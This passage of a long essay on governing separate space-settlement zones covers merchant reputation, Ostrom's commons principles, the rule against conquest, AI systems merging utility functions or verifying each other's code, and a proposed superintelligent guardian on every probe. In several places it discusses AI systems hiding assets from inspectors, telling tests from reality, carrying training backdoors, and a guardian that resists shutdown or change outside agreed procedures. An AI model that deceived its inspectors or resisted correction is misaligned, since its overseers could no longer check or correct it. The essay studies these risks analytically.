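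From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl probably looks much like one running hedonium, so Earl can't tell whether Andy has kept his side of the deal. Even if Earl learned that Andy was cheating, the news would be about two million years old, and Earl would have been making hedonium the whole time. Warning Andy's other trading partners might take even longer.

Even a perfectly accurate report would arrive two million years late, so better inspection would not make this trade work. Earl might do better with a closer partner. If the factions were mixed within every galaxy, as Tomasik suggested, many trades could be between neighbouring stars, where a discount rate of several per cent is low enough for them to work. Earl and Andy could also try to settle whether they can trust each other before the deal begins, by reading the code of the agents who will carry it out.

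### Reputation among merchants

Medieval merchants had a milder version of Earl's problem. They traded over long distances with people they might never meet again, so a victim's threat to stop trading with them was weak. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Milgrom, North and Weingast showed how a judge with no enforcement power could strengthen that threat.

In their model, a merchant can pay the judge a small fee to ask whether a possible partner has any unpaid judgements. A merchant who asks and is then cheated can bring a case. The judge may award damages but cannot collect them. If the cheat refuses to pay, the refusal goes on record, and later partners who ask will not trade honestly with him. The cheat will pay if his future trade is worth more than the damages. Merchants have a reason to buy the information because only those who have asked can sue. Each merchant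 needs to know only his possible partner's record. The judge might take bribes or blackmail honest traders, so the system works only if the judge's future fees are worth more than the bribe.

The model was meant to explain the fairs of Champagne, which drew merchants from much of Europe in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. But Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found that the counts of Champagne and other public authorities ran the courts, protected merchants on the road and enforced contracts. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that merchants kept agreements without rulers, even if the model is sound.

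The economic historian Avner Greif described a system that worked without a judge. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue, relied on overseas agents who could easily have stolen from them. According to Greif, they hired agents only from within their own group, and all of them would refuse to hire anyone who had cheated a member, so an agent who cheated risked far more than one employer's business. Edwards and Ogilvie challenged this account too, arguing that the letters contain little evidence of collective boycotts and that the traders used courts and worked with outsiders. Greif replied that courts played little part in the traders' dealings with agents. Both sides accept that news about a trader's conduct mattered, but they disagree about whether it could have been enough to keep agents honest without the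 law.

Reputation might work better in space in one respect, because a signal travels faster than a ship. A medieval swindler could sometimes reach a new town before the news did, but a trader who cheated someone and fled to another star would arrive after the warning. Early warning would not help against cheats like Andy, who stay at home and enjoy what they have already received. A boycott would also do little harm to a zone that could live well without trade. A network able to shut out cheats could also shut out honest newcomers, as Cowen argued about protection firms.

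### What keeps a commons going

Permanent punishment is a fragile way to enforce agreements. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone wrongly reports cheating, an agreement that ends at the first report will last only a hundred years on average. Working institutions usually have ways to check accusations and forgive small offences.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied farmers, fishers and herders who had managed shared water, fish or pasture for generations. Many economists had thought such people would ruin the resource unless a government or a private owner controlled it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom proposed eight principles that seemed to explain why some groups succeeded. She was also a leading scholar of polycentric orders, which have many independent decision-makers under shared rules.

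Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies relevant to these principles and coded 77 cases. They split three of the principles into two parts each. The success rates below come from their counts, and each row uses a different set of cases because most studies did not cover every principle.

| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
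|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
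| Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Smaller organisations nested within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success is most strongly associated with monitors who answer to the users. In one Nepalese forest, villagers hired, paid and supervised two guards. In another, local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not supervise them, and people were beginning to cut too much timber. Monitoring can also cost almost nothing. Farmers in a Peruvian irrigation system watered one section of land at a time, so everyone could see who was taking water.

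These are correlations, and causation may sometimes run the other way. One study of Indian forests found more guards where the forest was in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired them in response to the damage. Cox and colleagues are also uncertain whether the principles apply at other scales.

Zones could easily adopt some of Ostrom's principles, such as clear boundaries and penalties that start small, but others would be harder. A zone may not want monitors who answer to its rivals, for the same reasons that arms control is rare, and nobody can settle a dispute quickly across a thousand light years. Cox and colleagues also report an objection by Singleton and Taylor, who thought Ostrom's communities succeeded because their members were vulnerable to one another. Zones with strong defences would be much less vulnerable to one another, so the conditions that protect them from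 conquest could also make them worse at cooperating.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Merchants and farmers mostly had to restrain people about as strong as themselves. Restraining someone much stronger takes several parties acting together. Weingast analysed this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997).

In a small example in the spirit of Weingast's model, one powerful zone can take 3 a year from either of two weaker zones. It fails if both resist, but each weaker zone loses 1 by resisting. If the powerful zone attacks only the first, the second avoids that loss by staying out. But if staying out means that nobody will help the second zone later, it may lose 3 in every following year. The second zone therefore does better to help as long as it values next year at least a quarter as much as this one.

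The two weaker zones also have to agree on what counts as an attack. Otherwise the powerful zone can rob one of them while persuading the other that it has acted within its rights. Weingast's main historical example is seventeenth-century England. The Crown suppressed the Whigs with Tory support, and the two parties joined forces only after James II turned on the Tories as well. The settlement that followed in 1689 listed things that a monarch could not do, so that both parties would recognize a violation. No court could enforce this list against the king. It worked because people knew from it when to resist together, and because a king who expected that resistance had reason to stay within the limits.

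A constitution for zones could work the same way, provided its rules were clear enough for distant observers to recognise a violation. "No zone may send armed probes past this line" would be a better rule than "no zone may threaten another's way of life". The zones would also have to be able to respond in time. If the victim's allies were hundreds of light years away, the attack might be over before they learned of it.

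### The rule against conquest

The largest test on Earth of a rule with no sovereign to enforce it is the ban on taking territory by force. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against one another's territorial integrity, but the UN has no army of its own, and each of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto any action against itself.

Conquest has nevertheless become much rarer. *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher 2001) found that about 80% of territorial wars between 1648 and 1945 ended with territory changing hands, compared with about 30% afterwards. *The Internationalists* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2017) estimated that a state's yearly chance of suffering a conquest fell from 1.33% in the century before 1928 to 0.17% after 1948. In 1964 most of Africa's new governments agreed to keep the borders inherited from the colonial powers. Many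 of those borders were arbitrary, but everyone knew where they were supposed to be, and reopening one would have called the rest into question. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months.

It is hard to say how much of this the rule itself achieved, because nuclear weapons, American alliances and the falling economic value of land also made conquest less attractive in the same period. There were also exceptions, such as Morocco's seizure of most of Western Sahara and Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights. Altman (2020) found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but that states still often seized small areas, usually ones with few inhabitants or defenders, hoping the victim would not go to war over them.

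Russia's attack on Ukraine was a much larger violation. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022. That October, 143 states voted at the UN to condemn the second annexation, and many imposed sanctions or sent Ukraine weapons. The sanctions and weapons made the war far more expensive for Russia but did not reverse the annexations, and in 2025 Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine.

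By then the United States, the most powerful supporter of the rule against conquest, had begun to waver. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to office, refused to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. The next month the United States voted with Russia against a UN resolution that supported Ukraine's territorial integrity. An American peace plan that became public in November 2025 would have recognised Crimea and two other regions as Russian in practice. In January 2026 Trump pressed the claim to Greenland again and threatened European countries with tariffs, before saying that the United States would not use force. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal warned that a settlement in Ukraine could make conquest normal again.

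Weingast's model helps explain why these statements matter even where no troops move. Each state's willingness to defend the rule depends on whether it expects others to do so, and a leading power that treats a violation as negotiable lowers that expectation for everyone. The rule also restrains weak states much better than strong ones. A coalition forced Iraq out of Kuwait, but none was willing to fight a nuclear-armed Russia.

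Even the risk in the best years of this record would be too high for zones meant to last very long. At a yearly risk of 0.17%, a state has about an 82% chance of being conquered at least once in a thousand years. The rule would have to work far better than it has on Earth, or zones would need defences strong enough that they seldom had to rely on it.

### The state in the background

Many communities that seem to govern themselves have had a state above them. Mansbridge, in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, argues that Ostrom thought state action was often necessary to solve complex problems with shared resources. A state can supply neutral information, provide a place to bargain, help monitor compliance and punish violations, and threaten to impose a solution if the locals fail to agree. Irrigation communities in New Mexico, for example, still share water under agreements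 that courts helped them reach more than a century ago. No state sits above the countries facing international problems such as climate change, so Mansbridge concludes that people must build institutions to do this work.

Violence makes the problem harder. In a reply to Stringham, Mark Lutter argues that clubs of traders can rely on exclusion to punish cheats only because a state already prevents robbery. Without a state, he says, they may have to fight the people they exclude. James Hanley, another respondent, adds that traders can refuse to deal with someone who has cheated others, but victims don't choose to deal with an anonymous burglar. Zones would have the same problem with attacks they could not trace.

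Defenders of polycentric order can reply that states often do this work badly. Amsterdam's stockbrokers kept contracts that the courts refused to enforce. In Nepal, farmer-run irrigation systems generally delivered water more fairly and produced more rice than government-run ones. In a field experiment in Colombia, villagers who could talk to one another took less from a shared forest than those under an outside rule enforced by occasional inspections and fines. This is good evidence that a distant authority can manage a resource worse than its users do. It is weaker evidence that these people could have managed with no protection, because they all lived under governments that at least tried to stop their neighbours from robbing them.

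Another reply is that zones could obtain some of these services without a guardian. They could pay for an information service or a meeting place, neither of which needs superior force. Imposing a settlement on a powerful zone does need superior force, but even then something has to keep the enforcer within its limits. If Weingast is right, subjects restrain a ruler by being ready to resist together, so a state also depends on an agreement that no higher authority enforces. Creating a guardian would leave zones with one such agreement to maintain instead of many, but it would be much harder to keep if the guardian were stronger than all of them combined.

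Distance could also replace part of what a state does. If it makes defence strong enough, zones don't need a police force to stop their neighbours from robbing them. But the distances that make conquest difficult also delay punishment. Zones around neighbouring stars could enforce many agreements by reciprocity, since news takes only a few years to arrive, but they would also be close enough to fight. Zones in different galaxies would have little to fear from invasion and could live in peace with hardly any cooperation, but they would struggle to enforce a trade, a limit on dangerous experiments or a ban on cruelty.

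## Merged utility functions and verified agreements between AI systems

Trading partners as far apart as Earl and Andy would have to establish trust before a deal begins. People can't do this reliably because they can't inspect one another's intentions. AI systems might manage it by building a shared successor or by reading one another's code.

### Trade or merge

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems with two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, which means bargaining, enforcing contracts and coping with what each side hides. They can also merge, but then they face agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests. Two AI systems could merge without those losses by jointly building a third system whose goal was a weighted average of theirs, and transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would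 have to check the new system only once, during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing system is running. After the merger there would be no contract to enforce, because no separate parties would remain to break one. Some writers call such a merger a "value handshake".

Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots, much as retirees do in a foreign country, if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai answered that AI systems able to merge would not need laws among themselves. Dai also argued that a system that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't. If so, a zone whose people kept control of their AI systems might have to stay out of the mergers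 that made its neighbours stronger.

### What the successor would maximise

If the two parties' values are described by utility functions U₁ and U₂, the successor maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. This form comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states for an agent that acts on behalf of several parties. If the parties have the same beliefs, every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. A policy is efficient if no alternative would help one party without hurting another.

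Maximising a weighted sum can produce a very different outcome from the one the parties intended. Suppose agents A and B each value a divisible resource in proportion to how much of it they get, and they agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the successor devotes a share x to A's goals, its score is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x. This is highest at x = 1, so the successor gives everything to A's goals, which B would never have agreed to. Equal weights would not help much, because every split would then score 0.5 and the successor would have no reason to prefer an even one. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that the split the parties want maximises some weighted sum, but other splits may maximise the same sum.

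The parties could add a constraint that B's goals receive at least 40% of the resource. They could also have the successor draw lots, with a 60% chance that A's goals get everything, so that the expected shares are 60% and 40%. Neither measure is necessary if the agents have diminishing returns. If each agent values every doubling of its share equally, the successor maximises 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x), where x is the share for A's goals, and the best x is 0.6. If value grows with the square root of the share, A's goals get about 69%.

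Groups with modest wants get diminishing returns from extra resources, but groups whose values are linear in resources would need the constraint or the lottery. A successor that had to give each of these linear groups a fixed share would in effect be dividing territory among them.

A standard expected-utility maximiser would not choose the lottery, because it ranks gambles by the average value of their outcomes. In the example, giving A's goals everything scores 0.6, while the lottery scores only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average.

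Dai noticed this difficulty two months after proposing mergers, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In his example, one AI system wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item and 0 otherwise. If they split the universe in half, both get 0. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but in standard decision theory a gamble can never be better than the best of its outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational systems might be willing to merge only into a successor that was irrational by the usual definition, and that the definition needs expanding for agents that represent groups.

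The parties could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser of the winner's utility function. To stop the loser from backing out, both would have to hand over their assets before the toss.

### When the parties disagree about facts

A merger can also fail because it averages the systems' beliefs. In another of Dai's examples, two AI systems find a safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs $1, which could otherwise buy something worth 2, and each system values the contents at 3. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own guess. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying either one, and so try neither.

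Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that an efficient successor must instead judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It must also shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the successor observes. Under this rule the successor would try both combinations, since each guess looks worthwhile to the party that made it.

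Critch and Russell illustrate the shift in weight with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting it gives each of them 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed set of weights can produce this policy. The efficient successor multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what actually happened, so if Alice and Bob start out equal and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. If they had the same beliefs, the weights would never change and Harsanyi's formula would apply.

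Small differences in foresight add up. Suppose ten events happen, and A had given each a 60% probability while B had given each 50%. If they started with equal weights, A now has about 86% of the weight and B has 14%. After 50 such events, B has about 1/9,000 of the total. A religious community with mistaken beliefs about the physical world could lose nearly all its influence this way, even if its values did not depend on the mistake.

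Both parties accept these terms beforehand because each expects to be right. Critch and Russell add that the parties must still be willing to uphold the agreement after the successor has settled the bets, although they would have no choice after a full merger.

*Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* questions whether self-interested parties would want all these bets. The weights move exactly as money does among gamblers who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for what fraction of one's wealth to bet. But a slightly smaller weight often makes no difference to the successor's decisions, while crossing some threshold may change them completely. A selfish party would therefore ignore some bets and avoid others, even though the policy is efficient for the group. A zone that mainly wanted to survive might reasonably insist on a minimum weight and accept some loss of efficiency.

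### Programs that read each other

AI systems could also stay separate and make their promises checkable. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects (cheats). With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two copies of this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program defects. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Cooperation holds even in a single round, without future dealings or the threat of later punishment. This could help distant zones, provided each has a reliable copy of the program that will act for the other.

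Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, because a one-character difference between two programs is enough to cause defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies more flexible programs that try to prove things about each other. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

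Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. Each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate, which seems to create an endless regress. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, avoids the regress. It says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of it exists, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate. The copies find that proof and cooperate.

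CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, does surprisingly badly. Its code is DupocBot's with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. Duclaux and colleagues used this symmetry to show that the two programs must act in opposite ways when they meet. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it defects while CupodBot cooperates. By the same symmetry, two CupodBots defect against each other, because a proof of defection can cause the defection it predicts, just as a proof of cooperation can cause cooperation. The researchers checked their results in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. Some pairings remain open, because proving that a search will find nothing may take a longer proof than the search allows.

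Real agents would probably see only part of each other's workings. Duclaux and colleagues also gave eight programs imperfect evidence about their opponents, and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the evidence removed. In one set of simulations, the programs needed 80% confidence to cooperate. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency, but at 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed certainty cooperated fully only at 100% transparency. The thresholds depend on the programs and on how the open pairings turn out. But if zones faced a similar jump, better inspection might not increase cooperation until it passed a certain point.

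Transparency can fail to help even when it reveals a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it makes no new stable outcomes possible when each side can change what it will do without changing what the other sees.

### Revealing strength without revealing weakness

Zones may refuse inspection because it exposes their weak points. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, offer a way around this. In a version of their example with illustrative numbers, zones A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. B would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and A believes B is weak with probability 0.8. B would accept 30 if it is weak but would insist on 70 if it is strong. If A offers 30, it can expect 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58, whereas offering 70 leaves it with 30. A therefore offers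 30, and war follows if B is strong.

If a strong B could prove its strength, a split of 20 for A and 80 for B would be better for both than fighting. But inspectors who measured B's army would also learn where to attack it, so B keeps them out. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that reveal information only to a program that is committed to disclosing its own and carrying out the agreed settlement. They prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it, including outcomes that avoid war entirely.

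The parties would still have to show each other their code without revealing the secrets in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each could place a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment. The copies would inspect each other completely but report only what the programs had agreed to disclose, and the environment would erase itself if a copy tried to send out anything else. In theory this removes the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, though both zones would have to trust that the environment was sealed.

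### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code alone. The models read 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate of one in eight would be far too high for a treaty that a zone's survival depended on.

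Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before rewriting its own. The researchers told some agents to cooperate, some to deceive, and some only to maximise their score. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. In simulated evolution on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable. In a more complicated game of collecting coins on a grid, the score-maximisers displaced both.

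Binding commitments had a larger effect in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where six language models played four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player has an incentive to cheat. Without an arrangement to support cooperation, the newer models cheated almost every time. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved under different arrangements. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which users kept switching to whichever models scored best.

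| Arrangement | How it works | Gain achieved | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but players see records of past behaviour | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and again | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | A third party acts for those who delegate to it, by a published rule | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

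All these arrangements can in theory support full cooperation, so the differences reflect how easily the models reached it. Reputation worked worse when the models also saw the records of their partners' earlier partners, which is discouraging for zones that hope to rely on long chains of reports. The experiment is good evidence that self-interested AI systems can use enforceable agreements. It didn't test whether they could enforce agreements themselves, because the models proposed the contracts and voted on them, but the experimenters' software enforced the ones they agreed to.

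### Obstacles to verification

Every scheme of this kind depends on knowing that the code shown is the code that will run, which DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge is hard to prove. Joint construction avoids part of the problem, because both parties watch the successor being built. But each must also be sure that the other has handed over everything. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that a system could secretly change something in its surroundings before making itself transparent. For example, a zone might pass every inspection and still have a fleet programmed with its old goals hidden near a distant star.

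Dai's proposal also requires a utility function that the parties can read and combine, but systems that learn from data may not store one separately. *Commitment and credibility* doubts that outsiders could trust one part of a capable agent's reasoning in isolation, since the agent could use an honest part for dishonest ends. Two readers of the essay were more hopeful. One suggested that systems could exchange copies and simulate each other in invented situations, including opportunities for betrayal. The other thought that advanced neural networks might find it easier to scrutinise each other than to hide their intentions. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if a system can't distinguish them from the real situation. A chance to seize a galaxy might be very difficult to simulate convincingly.

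AI systems might also fight before they had solved these problems. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers this risk for artificial general intelligences, systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. Designing a transparent successor could take so long that a more reckless rival gained a decisive lead. The ability to start a destructive war might also arrive before the ability to inspect another system's workings. Zones would face these dangers mainly early in settlement, when their defences would also be weakest. A more lasting limit is that finding out how willing a whole civilisation is to fight may require simulating it, which would take a great deal of computing power.

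Even with perfect verification, AI systems could commit too early to incompatible demands. Suppose two systems are dividing 100, and each can commit itself to demanding either 60 or 40. A demand for 40 always succeeds. A demand for 60 succeeds only if the other side demands 40, and otherwise both get nothing. If each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will demand 40, demanding 60 is worth 42 on average, compared with a certain 40, so both demand 60 and fight. Writers call this a commitment race because each system has a reason to commit before the other does. Verifying the commitments after both have been made would only show that they are incompatible.

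Clifton suggests commitments with fallbacks, so that if two systems find their demands incompatible, they move on to another round of bargaining. This would help if both sides adopted compatible fallbacks before the race began. Another proposal, surrogate goals, would make a system respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what it really values. A threatener might then choose the harmless threat, which would do much less damage if carried out.

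Modest improvements in credibility could also make matters worse by encouraging more threats. *Commitment and credibility* argues, however, that better credibility would help cooperative promises more than threats, because verifying a complicated commitment takes work from both sides and the target of a threat has no reason to help. The exception is a threat that relies on a simple automatic device anyone can understand, such as a weapon that fires unless someone pays.

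### Is the successor a singleton?

Dai expected that a society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton. If every zone joined, the successor would control all their resources and have no rival, which fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton. A merger of only a few zones might still draw in the rest, as a strong alliance would.

Dai also thought this merging might stop once only two blocs remained. Minds that could not build a joint successor might instead rewrite themselves to share a common goal and have a trusted third party confirm the change, but the last two blocs would have no third party to do this.

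The parties could preserve separate ways of life by writing into the successor's goals that each community keeps its own territory and rules, which the successor would then protect. But if they described those goals badly, they could no longer correct the successor. A successor spread over many galaxies would also have to act through copies that could not consult one another, so it would remain a singleton only as long as the copies kept the same aims.

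Zones that relied on readable programs would remain separate powers, even if they needed help reading them. *Commitment and credibility* proposes an arbiter, and one reader asked whether it would be a singleton. It would not meet Bostrom's definition, because it would only judge promises and would not control territory or taxation. But the zones could not check what else it might do with its superior computing power.

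## A guardian built to keep the peace

A successor to two merged zones would have to pursue everything its makers value, so a mistake about any one value could ruin it. Some writers would instead give a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, only a night-watchman's job of keeping the peace. Nozick and Alexander wanted such a limited authority but could not explain what would keep it within its limits. The newer proposals depend on engineers being able to build an enforcer whose goals would not lead it to exceed them.

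### A superintelligence created by treaty

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the United States and China sign a treaty to build one artificial superintelligence (ASI) to keep the peace between them. Without a treaty, a country about to lose the race to superintelligence might start a nuclear war rather than let its rival win. The essay assumes that the two countries are in such a race, that superintelligence will arrive suddenly, though perhaps more slowly than in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and that researchers have mostly learned how to make AI systems trustworthy. Its author later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering a very similar idea in 2022.

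The watchman would stop invasions, genocides and large biological attacks, and leave ordinary crime to governments. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also block or inspect the training of any AI system that might rival it. It would keep improving itself so that it could safely allow more capable systems over time, rather than hold back AI progress forever. It would prevent lasting dictatorships enforced by AI, and resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims outside the agreed procedures.

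Another of the guardian's duties is to stop premature claims to space. In one thought experiment, England in 1700 gives the other great powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way beyond the Earth. Nobody should respect such a treaty today, because the signatories did not speak for later generations or understand what they were giving up. Other countries could ignore the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered world because nobody was strong enough to enforce it. One reader used that example to argue that the duty is unnecessary, since countries ignore absurd claims. But a guardian that protected property could make a foolish claim permanent, so it would need a rule about which claims to recognise.

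The major powers would first agree on a written list of the watchman's duties. They would then observe its training closely enough to be sure that the developers had used that list and had not hidden a backdoor, a secret way to change the system's behaviour. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends how governments should handle AI, has a more detailed monitoring plan. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the United States and China would jointly control new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both could audit. *AI 2040* estimates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5%.

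This could largely rule out a secret rival to the watchman, but inspectors who saw every step of the watchman's training might still not know what goals it had learned. Another LessWrong reader pointed to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. The reader argued that the watchman would probably acquire values beyond its job, so nobody could rely on it to be politically neutral.

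Amending or retiring the watchman would take a consensus of the major powers of the day. The treaty would not name them, because the United States and China may not matter much in a century. A consensus rule lets any power that benefits from the current arrangement block a change. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends that major new institutions should instead need reauthorisation after a set period. Its precedent is Intelsat, an American-led satellite network whose initial agreements were interim, which helped persuade other countries to join. An expiry date would be more dangerous for a guardian than for other institutions, because zones would spend its last years preparing for the day when nobody could stop them from fighting.

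If the powers could not trust a single system, each could build its own. A Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, while an American one oversaw everyone else. But the American watchman might try to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese watchman tried to stop the American one from interfering. The essay leaves open how to settle such a dispute. Another variant has one system decide what to do, a second check that the decision is within the mandate, and a third carry it out. A much weaker watchman would have no weapons and rely on diplomacy.

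### A copy on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published in August 2026, extends the idea to other stars. It develops a remark in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*. In that scenario, governments give trusted AI systems final control over weapons in about 2040, while human leaders continue to decide policy. If a president tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI would refuse. The supplement then considers how to divide the galaxies. Astral Codex Ten reports that the *AI 2040* team kept this out of the main text because it feared officials in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

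One idea in the supplement is to distribute space resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. It suggests protecting the resulting claims by putting a superintelligent watchman on every probe sent to settle another star, to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought would have the watchman also watch for catastrophes and extreme suffering, and describes how the system would spread.

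1. Every probe leaving the solar system carries a copy. Slow probes that cannot build copies of themselves might be harmless without one, but nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, and settlers might outrun or overpower a watchman that came later. Launches may have to wait until people have agreed on the design and understand the dangers better.
2. The watchman keeps decisive power in the new colony, which means that it could defeat everyone else there. It monitors the growth of industry and allows new superintelligences only if they share its aims or cannot interfere with it.
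3. No probe leaves the colony without a copy of its own, and none may break the agreed limits on racing.
4. The watchman enforces a short code, which requires everyone to respect property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Inhabitants otherwise govern themselves.
5. It accepts changes to its policies from legitimate authorities, such as a new prohibition that everyone has voted for or a warning about a newly discovered danger.

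The watchman could also enforce voluntary contracts between star systems. It could check, for example, that Andy was running the copies of Earl that he had promised. Forethought is less sure whether the watchman should collect taxes for public goods.

Enforcement has to be local because help from elsewhere would come too late, and each neighbour would prefer to leave punishment to the others. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the length of a nineteenth-century voyage from England to Australia. A message to the nearest stars takes about 16 times as long. A guardian that arrives with the first settlers also has the defender's advantage, because it never has to fight its way in.

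Together the watchmen would probably count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because no one could challenge them and they would control who may hold which territory. Unlike a world government, they would not make laws for the zones or have to consult a capital before acting. They would have as much power as a superintelligence that reshaped every star system according to its own idea of the good, but they would not use it that way.

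One reader of the LessWrong proposal could not believe in a machine that is "in charge of the world, but also really chill". Another asked why anyone who could build a reliable guardian would not build a system to maximise flourishing instead. But people disagree about what flourishing is, which is why they would want separate zones.

### One shared flaw

Forethought wants the watchmen to be 100% reliable, meaning that the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future should be far below one. If billions of galaxies each hold millions of settled systems, there will be at least 10¹⁵ copies. To keep the expected number of failures to 0.01, each copy could have at most a one-in-10¹⁷ chance of ever failing. Backups and error correction might achieve this for random faults, but they wouldn't correct a design mistake, which every copy would share.

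Using several designs would reduce some dangers and increase others. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, and ten designs each guard a tenth of the zones.

| | One design | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least some zones have a flawed watchman | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all zones have a flawed watchman | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
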